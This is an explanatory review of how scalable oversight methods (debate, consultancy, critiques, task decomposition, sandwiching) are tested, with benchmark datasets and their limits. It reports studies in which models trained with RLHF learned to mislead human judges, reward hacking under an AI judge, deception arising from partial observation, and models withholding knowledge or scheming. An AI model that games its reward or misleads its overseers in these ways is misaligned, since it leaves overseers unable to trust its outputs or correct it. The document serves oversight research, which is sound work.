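# Testing whether scalable oversight methods improve supervision: benchmarks and evaluation protocols

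## What does it mean for an oversight method to improve supervision?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. An oversight method, which many papers call a "protocol", is a fixed procedure for judging an AI system's output with AI help. The judge is the person or weaker model who gives the final judgement. In direct labelling, the judge works without AI help. To test whether a method beats direct labelling, experimenters must know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and hide it from the judge.

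Suppose that someone who cannot program has to decide whether a piece of AI-written code is correct. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder named "/safedir". The model's solution checks whether the file's full path begins with the folder's name. This works on ordinary files, but it can also let through a file in a folder named "/safedir-private", because that name begins with the same characters. The ground truth is that the code is flawed. A non-programmer working alone sees tidy code that appears to do the job and has little reason to reject it.

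### How judgements become training signals and checks

Developers use such judgements in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. People also use judgements to check what finished models do, when deciding whether to run the code or stop the agent. A wrong verdict at that stage lets one bad function through, while repeated wrong verdicts in training shape everything the model writes afterwards.

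*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task: those a program can score without a human judge, such as winning at Go; those a person can demonstrate or judge; and those "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. Direct labelling suits the second kind. It starts to fail when the judge cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, which happens even on tasks much easier than setting economic policy.

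Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-generated analyses of sales data, with plain-language explanations in place of the code. They warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding them. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. The sample was small, but the conditions favoured the participants, because most people who read an AI's analysis get neither a warning nor a bonus.

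Programming skill helps less than one might expect. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. They were just as confident about the incorrect assertions as about the correct ones.

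This pattern is dangerous in training because a model can earn more reward by making wrong outputs more convincing. Let *c* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, *a* the rate at which judges approve correct outputs, and *b* the rate at which they approve wrong ones. If approval is the reward, the average reward is *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*. Training can raise this average by raising *c*, which is what the developers want, or by raising *b*. At the programmers' rates of *a* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.51, with half the outputs correct, ten more correct outputs in every hundred add 0.023 to the average reward. Ten more approvals for every hundred wrong outputs add 0.05, more than twice as much. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares rewarding approval to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert.

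*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its score without doing the task better. To imitate hurried human review, the researchers rewarded a small coding model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, though the programs were hardly more often correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

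Hiring more judges solves only part of this problem, because averaging many ratings cancels out random errors but not the errors judges share, which a model can learn to exploit. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces shared errors to limited attention, cognitive biases and gaps in reasoning. It gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether code will run by reading it.

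### The main oversight methods

Each of the following methods gives the judge something that direct labelling lacks.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or for and against a single answer, and the judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a zero-sum game in which the systems take turns making short statements. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. If the claim holds for the file function, a system that defends the code will eventually have to explain away "/safedir-private".

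In consultancy, only one AI system argues, and experimenters assign its answer, often at random. The judge can usually question the system before deciding. In open consultancy, the system chooses its own answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

A critique is an AI-written account of the flaws in an output, which the judge reads alongside the output. For the file function, OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, wrote that the check was insecure, partly because someone could give another folder a similar name. The non-programmer can use this critique without knowing Python, because they can see that "/safedir-private" begins with "/safedir". But McAleese and colleagues found that critics also report bugs that do not exist, so a judge who believes every critique will reject good code.

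Task decomposition splits a hard judgement into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues proposed a version in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns from the combined result. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model divided AI-written programs into small functions before people tried to repair them. Less experienced programmers fixed 63.3% of the divided programs, compared with 30.0% of the originals. Experts working on the originals fixed 56.7%.

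Hybrid human-AI rating divides the items between people and an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) kept an AI rater's verdict on a factual claim when the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the combination on 89.3%. When the people also saw the AI's search results, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. The gain depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the AI scored 60.5% and unassisted people scored 71.3%.

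### Improvement as a comparison

AI help does not automatically make a judge more accurate. When Kaufman and Murali added AI-written explanations to the assertions, the programmers did no better overall, and poor explanations left them more confident than no explanation. When Virk and Liu laid out each analysis as separate steps, eight of nine participants spotted a pricing error, compared with five of ten before this change. When the analysis also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine spotted it. The groups are tiny, but these results are reason enough to test whether a form of help works before relying on it.

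A test of an oversight method must show that the same judge, given the same items and comparable resources, judges more accurately with the method than without it. If a non-programmer judges 55 of 100 functions correctly alone and would judge 70 correctly with critiques, the critiques improve accuracy by 15 percentage points. The test must include correct functions as well as flawed ones, because if all of them were flawed, a critique that made the judge reject everything would earn a perfect score.

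A person who has read the critique can't go back to judging without it, so nobody can cleanly observe both halves of this comparison. One solution is to ask each person twice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each person's answer to a question about science or technology, showed them a debate, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Some of this gain might come from having a second chance to think. But people in the consultancy condition also answered twice, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time could mask a small benefit from thinking again. The other solution is to randomly assign judges or items to the conditions and compare averages.

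A high score is hard to interpret without a comparison of either kind. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots that resemble the running example. Five judges with no programming experience had to pick which of two outputs a given function would produce, after a debate or a consultancy between AI models. They were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot. But there was no direct labelling condition, and one judge reported having worked through the computation unaided, so we can't tell from those scores how much the debates helped, if at all.

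The statement should include the time used, because extra time can itself help a judge. A judge with a critique and thirty minutes may beat a judge with ten minutes and no critique only because of the extra time. In the decomposition experiment, Wen and colleagues measured time as well as quality, and found that less experienced programmers needed 12 minutes rather than 40 to reach the same level of test performance. The computation used also matters when choosing between methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, with AI judges, a single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate with less computation.

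### Better answers, better rewards, stronger models

Papers on oversight methods tend to conflate three claims: that a method gives better answers now, that it gives a better reward signal for training, and that it will keep working on stronger models. One of these claims can be true of a method even if the other two are false.

Testing the claim about better answers requires only the comparison above and ground truth to score it. In the running example, the claim holds if non-programmers sort good functions from bad ones more accurately with critiques than alone. For this claim, it does not matter whether they check each critique or adopt the critic's verdict without reading the critique, because both will raise the score if the critic is usually right.

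There is some evidence that people defer in this way. Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard exam questions better than either the people or the assistant alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on the factual exam questions, accuracy was highest when people did not converse with the assistant at all and fell as conversations grew longer. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and deferring when they didn't. That strategy can outperform both the person and the assistant alone, even if the person never catches the assistant in an error. In the paper's own experiment, people with free access to a model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%.

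Improving the reward signal is a stricter requirement than improving the judge's accuracy, because the reward has to favour right answers over wrong ones from the same model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary method, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever answer the model chooses. The model they tried chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be over 90% accurate. Yet right and wrong answers would earn the same reward, so training would not favour right ones. Real judges can come close to this. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong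 one.

When a judge wrongly rejects sound code, the model misses a reward it deserved. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge approves flawed code, the model learns that flawed work is acceptable. Evidence that an oversight method improves the training signal should therefore start with separate error rates for right and wrong outputs. It is complete only with a training run in which the judge's verdicts are the sole source of reward and the experimenters use ground truth to check whether the model improves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. With an AI judge alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When a critic was added, accuracy held up for much longer. Most experiments stop before training, and Kenton and colleagues stated in 2024 that judge accuracy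 without training is a proxy for a method's value as a training signal.

Supporting the claim about stronger models requires evidence of a trend. Experimenters hold the judge fixed, make the supervised model more capable, and measure whether the method's benefit grows or shrinks. They can do this with present models on tasks where the model outperforms the judge but experts still know the answer, a design known as sandwiching. Kenton and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debating models got stronger, which is the hoped-for direction. Accuracy on the items the model gets wrong is more informative than overall accuracy, which can mislead because a judge who always defers to the model will also improve as the model does, until the remaining errors are the ones that matter.

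Even a good trend has to be extrapolated to stronger models. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that these experiments rely on current models to imitate a dishonest model when told to, which they may do poorly. The NYU team dropped its project largely because its models argued so badly for wrong answers that non-programmers were not fooled. A stronger model might hide a flaw in the file function that the critic misses, or one that the critic finds but can explain only in terms a non-programmer can't check.

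## How can oversight of a stronger model be tested with the models we have?

In sandwiching, people who perform worse than a current model act as judges, and people who still perform better than it supply the ground truth. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and named it after the model's position between the two groups.

### Cotra's proposal and the rules that followed

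Cotra's starting point was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training data included enough medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but its answers tended to resemble a random internet user's. People with less medical knowledge than the model had no obvious way to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had got it. Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks like this one, which no simple program can score.

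In Cotra's proposal, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, which shows how well it can do the task. They then try to match that performance using a process that non-experts can carry out. In one example, which closely resembles the file function, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot code try to train it equally well. In another, people fluent in English and French train a translation model, and then people who know only one of the languages try to do as well using a dictionary. Cotra expected the non-experts to need several kinds of help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way of splitting the problem among many people. The process also had to work without the researchers' knowledge of the field, and without much more human effort if the model became ten or a hundred times larger.

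Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol with rules for each party. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. They may question the model, change its instructions or retrain it. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything experts have already written. For example, non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice from a model can't consult the medical literature, because people supervising a superhuman model would have no textbook to consult either.

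The model must be able to perform the task well with modest retraining or better prompting, but perform worse when simply asked. The experts don't take part until the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then compare the resulting model with one trained under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts' model falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and begin another cycle. After enough cycles, they judge whether any method of that type works and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

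If non-experts match the experts only after several corrected attempts, the method has only partly succeeded. Bowman and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could apply correctly the first time, without expert feedback, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The non-experts also need good grounds for their confidence, because in real use no expert will correct their mistakes afterwards.

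### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a much simpler experiment than their protocol describes. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model of 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects such as law. The other worked on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test built on stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers set a five-minute limit to keep participants from reading it in full.

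Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then a separate 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each task because that person scored higher alone than the model did (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and so did not fit the role of non-expert. The accuracies below come from the remaining eight participants.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
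|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten percentage points above its best solo score on both tasks, but about 15 points below the experts on MMLU and 17 below on QuALITY. The experiment showed that suitable tasks existed in 2022, but it left out most of what makes oversight hard. Participants could only talk to the model, so the experiment did not show whether their judgements would have trained a better one. It used an answer key in place of experts and did not measure how well the same model would have done under expert supervision. It also did not try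 methods such as debate, for which free conversation was meant to be a simple baseline.

The researchers revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Supervisors of a superhuman model would not have this feedback. Even with it, the participants were overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they could not check, even though the assistant had no instruction or incentive to mislead them.

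### Ways of making a capability gap

The judge in this experiment lacked expertise on MMLU and time on QuALITY. Later experiments have put judges at other kinds of disadvantage. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that every present design, including their own, only approximates the gap between people and a superhuman system. The choice of disadvantage matters because an oversight method may overcome one kind and be useless against another.

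**Time limits** are practical because the same readers can supply the ground truth when they have no limit. They also reproduce a constraint that real supervisors face. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that people who ask an AI to build software are often weak supervisors because they lack the expertise, time and attention to specify and check everything. But a hurried reader may lack only time and be able to understand every sentence of the story. A method that merely points to the right page will help this reader a great deal, but it will do little for someone who could not understand the page.

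**Hiding the source text** prevents the judge from looking up the relevant page. In several debate studies, the AI systems can read a QuALITY story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes two advantages of this design: the judge's reasoning stays intact, and the experimenters know exactly what information the AI is acting on. However, a future system will probably also reason better than its judges and persuade them more skilfully. Hiding the text is like hiding the file function from a competent programmer, whereas the non-programmer in the running example can see the code but can't understand it.

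**Missing expertise** reproduces that problem more directly. Carro and colleagues asked lay people questions on topics such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. These questions required specialised facts but little reasoning, so they do not test what happens when a judge can't follow a long argument. Experimenters also have to check that the expertise really is missing, as Bowman and colleagues' two excluded participants show. The answers that Carro and colleagues collected before each debate provide this check. Across their experiments, people began at 48.5%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. AI judges began at 79.6% when the researchers left their beliefs alone. They averaged about 52% across the conditions in which the researchers induced true or false beliefs about the topic, so the researchers had induced much of the AI judges' apparent ignorance.

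**Tools given only to the AI** let experimenters widen its advantage over the judge without changing the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to AI systems arguing about school mathematics problems, but not to the judge, and tested two of the models with and without it. This puts the judge in the position of a supervisor who can't rerun a system's searches or simulations. A calculator is a mild advantage, because the judge understands multiplication and could check a disputed calculation by hand. A large simulation might produce a number that the judge can neither reproduce nor interpret.

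**A partial view of the AI's actions** matters more now that AI agents take on tasks with hundreds of steps. According to *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent's activity can be too extensive and complex for its users to follow. Experimenters can recreate this by showing a judge only part of the record. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored the steps of an agent that had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. When the judge saw only what came before each step, it gave 0.79 to putting the mug away too early and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole record, it gave opening the microwave 0.76. Across the tasks, seeing the full record moved an action's rank by an average of 3.3 places.

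In that experiment, the researchers decided what to hide and had no motive to make the agent look good, whereas a model in training may have an incentive to look good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that RLHF can produce deceptive behaviour when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. It adds, more speculatively, that future models may influence what people observe by reporting the outcomes of their own actions. Giving judges a fixed partial record does not test for this influence, and restoring the full record does not help a judge who has no time to read it.

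**Using a weaker model as the judge** gives the supervised model an advantage in reasoning as well as knowledge. Kenton and colleagues chose this design in 2026 to imitate a company that uses its previous model to supervise the training of the next. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66% of the mathematics problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the gap opened during the experiment, as it might in practice. Google DeepMind warns in its report that a weak model may reason too poorly to follow a good argument, which makes its verdicts noisy in a way that a person's would not be. The gap between a small model and a large one may also be very unlike the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

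A model that does better on general benchmarks may not be better at the task a given oversight method relies on. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped weak AI judges only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a model can be much better at solving problems without being better at this. Experimenters should therefore measure the gap between the two models on the stronger model's task in the method before they interpret a success or a failure.

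### Artificial sandwiching

Sandwiching experiments with human judges usually take several weeks to set up, and participants may need tens of minutes for each question. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker or deliberately restricted model replaces the non-experts, and an answer key or another model replaces the experts. This lets researchers try a new method in hours. They can also use any task the weaker model fails at, as long as that model can make a serious attempt at judging.

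Zhou and colleagues used mostly artificial sandwiching to test a form of task decomposition. A non-expert wants a website, such as a platform for sharing recipes, and the stronger model has to write the full list of requirements. The method breaks the request into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 played the user and another model graded the results on 37 cases. With GPT-5 as the writer, the document satisfied 67.0% of the user's requirements when the method was used, compared with 50.3% after free conversation. The researchers also compared the simulated user with real ones and ran some tests with people. However, the simulated user's instructions contained the complete intended design, while a real customer may not have decided most of it. The simulation therefore tests whether the method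 can draw out preferences that already exist, and is weaker evidence of whether it helps people form them.

A more basic objection to artificial sandwiching is that a gap in ability is not the same as a model withholding what it knows. If the weak and strong models are both ordinary assistants and the strong one always gives its best answer, the weak model does best by accepting every answer, as the judge does in OpenTrust. Cotra's GPT-3 example was different, because the model appeared to have medical knowledge that it wasn't using. A good oversight method might bring out an answer that a model is withholding, but only greater ability will help a model that lacks the answer. An experiment in which the strong model fails only for lack of ability can't show whether a method works on a model that withholds answers.

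Researchers can add the missing conflict to an experiment. Debate already includes it when a debater must defend the wrong answer, which is why Bowman and colleagues thought debate fit particularly well with sandwiching. With other methods, researchers can instruct a model to mislead the judge. Adding random mistakes to the model's answers is easier but less useful, because random mistakes are not concentrated where the judge is least likely to look.

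A model instructed to behave badly may also be a weak substitute for one that learned to do so in training. In one of their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues prompted the model to behave badly and then rewarded it according to the judge's verdicts. Its accuracy improved despite the prompt. It improved more with a critic, which is encouraging for debate, but it also improved when the AI judge worked alone, so ordinary reward can apparently undo some of a prompt's effect. A model that had learned to withhold knowledge in earlier training might be harder to correct, and this experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

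*Synthetic scalable oversight* proposes replacing people with tiny trained agents, and language with an artificial network of claims in which some claims support or undermine others. Because the researchers build the network, they know the truth however large it grows, and can see whether a method that works on small problems fails on large ones. Sandwiching cannot do this for problems that the experts can't solve. So far the researchers have trained agents with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total on a simplified version of mathematics, in which the agents cooperate to prove theorems. The debate version is still only a design, and it defines the truth as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument, so it can't reveal errors that the judge would make even then. Any result also depends on how closely the network resembles real arguments, which the researchers describe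 as the hardest part to get right.

### The shrinking range of usable tasks

Sandwiching needs tasks that are too hard for the judge but easy enough for experts to determine the correct answer. Google DeepMind's report describes a related difficulty for debate experiments, since ordinary human feedback already works well on simple tasks and current models are too weak for training to get started on very complex ones. In 2022 the range of suitable tasks was still wide. On MMLU, the best score that Bowman and colleagues' model achieved alone was 24 points below the estimate for experts.

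By 2026, models were starting to do too well on familiar tasks for researchers to measure improvement. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues that used MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems than their own. The model had largely mastered these problems before training began, and judging the answers was also nearly solved. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, which weakened it enough to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues instead used harder, competition-style questions, but these will work only until models master them too.

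Mathematical tasks can have a ground truth even without human experts to provide it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. A program verified each step, so nobody had to be better at mathematics than Claude to know that the proof was correct. Such tasks can still supply the correct answers for an oversight experiment if the experimenters hide the checker from the judge. But they need oversight least, and Cotra had deliberately excluded tasks that can be scored automatically. Anthropic makes a similar distinction within AI safety research. It had Claude work on alignment failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks can measure success there, and contrasted these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight.

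Models still fail at some expert work. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They also favoured specific and conventional proposals, even when those features carried the flaw. This kind of task looks promising for sandwiching, but the correct answers were known because the flaws were planted, and a model's failure to spot a flaw does not prove that a human reviewer would have caught it. Real proposals can also have several weaknesses at once, and sometimes the only way to tell which design is better is to run both.

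Experts may not agree about such cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The paper predicts that human experts will disagree on questions like this even after the problem is broken into parts. The range of tasks suitable for sandwiching is therefore shrinking, because models are catching up with experts on questions with clear-cut answers, and experts may not provide a single answer to score against on the questions models still find hard. It is uncertain how fast this range is shrinking, because none of these studies directly compares experts with the best models over a wide range of tasks.

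Some problems now span so many fields that no single specialist can solve them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only which answers are definitely wrong. For example, a cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

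## What makes a task a fair test of oversight?

Suppose experimenters collect a hundred AI-written functions to find out whether critiques help non-programmers judge them. They need reliable ground truth about which functions are flawed. As in any sandwiching experiment, the non-programmers have to do poorly alone and the critic has to do better. The flawed functions have to look sound, as the file function does, because non-programmers can reject code that crashes immediately without a critic's help. Finally, the functions should be new to the judge and the AI so that neither can answer from memory.

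These conditions are in tension because the judge needs more help with a harder question, but the experimenters are also less sure of its answer.

### Questions that are hard for the judge but have a known answer

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of reader to identify hard questions and to establish the correct answers, varying the time allowed. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write four-option questions about stories and magazine articles. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, while three to five others read the whole text without a time limit. The researchers took the majority answer of the untimed readers and the writer as the ground truth, and dropped questions that most readers found ambiguous. Of the 6,737 questions that remained, the 3,360 that most timed readers got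 wrong became the hard subset. When new readers voted in groups of three with no time limit, their answers matched the ground truth on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

The wrong options are plausible, partly because writers earned bonuses for questions that fooled hurried readers. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives 26.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But readers judged that answering required a third of the text or more in only about a quarter of their ratings of the hard questions. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from finding the right passage rather than understanding it.

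GPQA suits experiments with judges who lack expertise. It has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. The 198-question Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

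Selecting questions that non-experts got wrong makes the judges look weaker than they are, because some of those mistakes were bad luck. A new group of non-experts would probably do better on the same questions. The same applies to QuALITY's hard subset. Experimenters should measure how well their own judges do alone instead of using the published figure.

### Solutions with annotated errors

An answer key can't reveal whether a judge rejected a flawed solution for the right reason. A non-programmer might reject the file function because the code looks too short, and an accuracy score would count that as a success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, addressed this with five datasets of long solutions in which experts located or described the errors:

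- GPQA Diamond Plus pairs 191 of the Diamond questions with a correct solution and a deceptive one. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them, aiming to fool non-experts who had a calculator and web access.
- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 80% incorrectly. Clinicians commented on its explanations. The researchers kept only questions whose answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search.
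- Modified TheoremQA has 95 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, each with a correct solution and a corrupted one.
- Python650 has 648 programming problems, about half of them with a bug planted in the solution. Each comes with an AI-written argument that the code works and another that it doesn't.
- CELS has 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two specialists checked every sentence.

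The later conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* (2026), asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. Another model decided whether their description of the error matched the expert's. The table gives the share of errors identified by the best model and by the human experts.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
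| Medical explanations | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about code with the wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |

Experts clearly led only in Lojban, and only in the March 2025 version. OpenAI's o3 model then caught up with them. Their small lead in surgery is based on 39 flawed sentences and is within the margin of error. The low scores on arguments with faulty reasoning but the right verdict are hard to interpret, because the experts often disagreed about what was wrong.

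GPQA Diamond Plus has no human score for comparison, so the researchers gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model without this help. Models were therefore still missing errors that they could find when given the right answer.

Models that are about equally good at detecting flawed solutions can differ in how well they identify the error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying what was wrong. An experiment that scored only the verdict of correct or flawed would miss this difference, and a critic that flags a flawed solution for the wrong reason may not help on harder problems.

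The medical set also shows how hard it is to get reliable ground truth. The clinician whose judgements served as the human comparison accepted 92% of the correct explanations but also 56% of the flawed ones, so one clinician's opinion would have made a poor answer key. The researchers used the exam's official answers and set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. Excluding these questions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but probably removes some of the hardest questions, where a judge would most need help.

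Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they used may not resemble those of a deceptive model, which could learn in training what its particular judge overlooks.

### Tasks that a program can check

With code, experimenters can run each program on test inputs instead of asking an expert, but the tests can be wrong too. CodeContests is a widely used collection of problems from programming competitions. Competition sites don't publish their tests, so its makers generated many new tests by altering existing ones. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write a program for each problem to check whether test inputs obeyed the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. The researchers then ran the original tests on competitors' programs that the dataset already labelled correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems,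 the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Invalid inputs were one cause. Another was that some problems have several right answers and the tests accepted only one.

CodeContests+ replaces the tests for 11,690 problems and reports how often each problem's new tests accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. An experimenter can use these rates to keep only the problems where both are at least 90%.

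In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two had solved. The best AI system scored 3% in May 2025. These puzzles are a poor test of whether AI help improves human judgement, because ordinary people can solve them. They are better suited to experiments in which a weaker model is the judge.

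Elasky and colleagues used both datasets in this way after finding that most alternatives were saturated or had unreliable labels. They took 976 problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. On the puzzles, the two supervised models solved 60.5% and 62.5% alone, and their judges solved 28.8% and 12.5%. On code, each supervised model solved only 8 to 14 percentage points more problems than its judge. A method could therefore do better on one dataset than the other simply because the judge had more room to improve.

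### Saturation

A dataset is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Models have quickly approached this point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Its makers rejected any question that AI could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and the top score at its release in early 2025 was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the newer model had tools, which may account for part of the rise. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

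A dataset can also be too hard for an oversight experiment, which needs a mixture of right and wrong answers. When a model scores 8%, a judge who rejects every answer is right 92% of the time. When a model scores 74.2%, about 26 out of 100 answers are wrong, which gives the judge more to do than the exam did when it was new.

GPQA Diamond is now too easy to be a useful test for the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports a top score of 95.45% and says that the company no longer runs the test on new models. At that score, a model answers only nine of the 198 questions wrong, too few to show whether a critique helps the judge catch wrong answers. Some of the nine may be correct, because the experts who reviewed the set for Recchia and colleagues disagreed with the question authors on seven questions.

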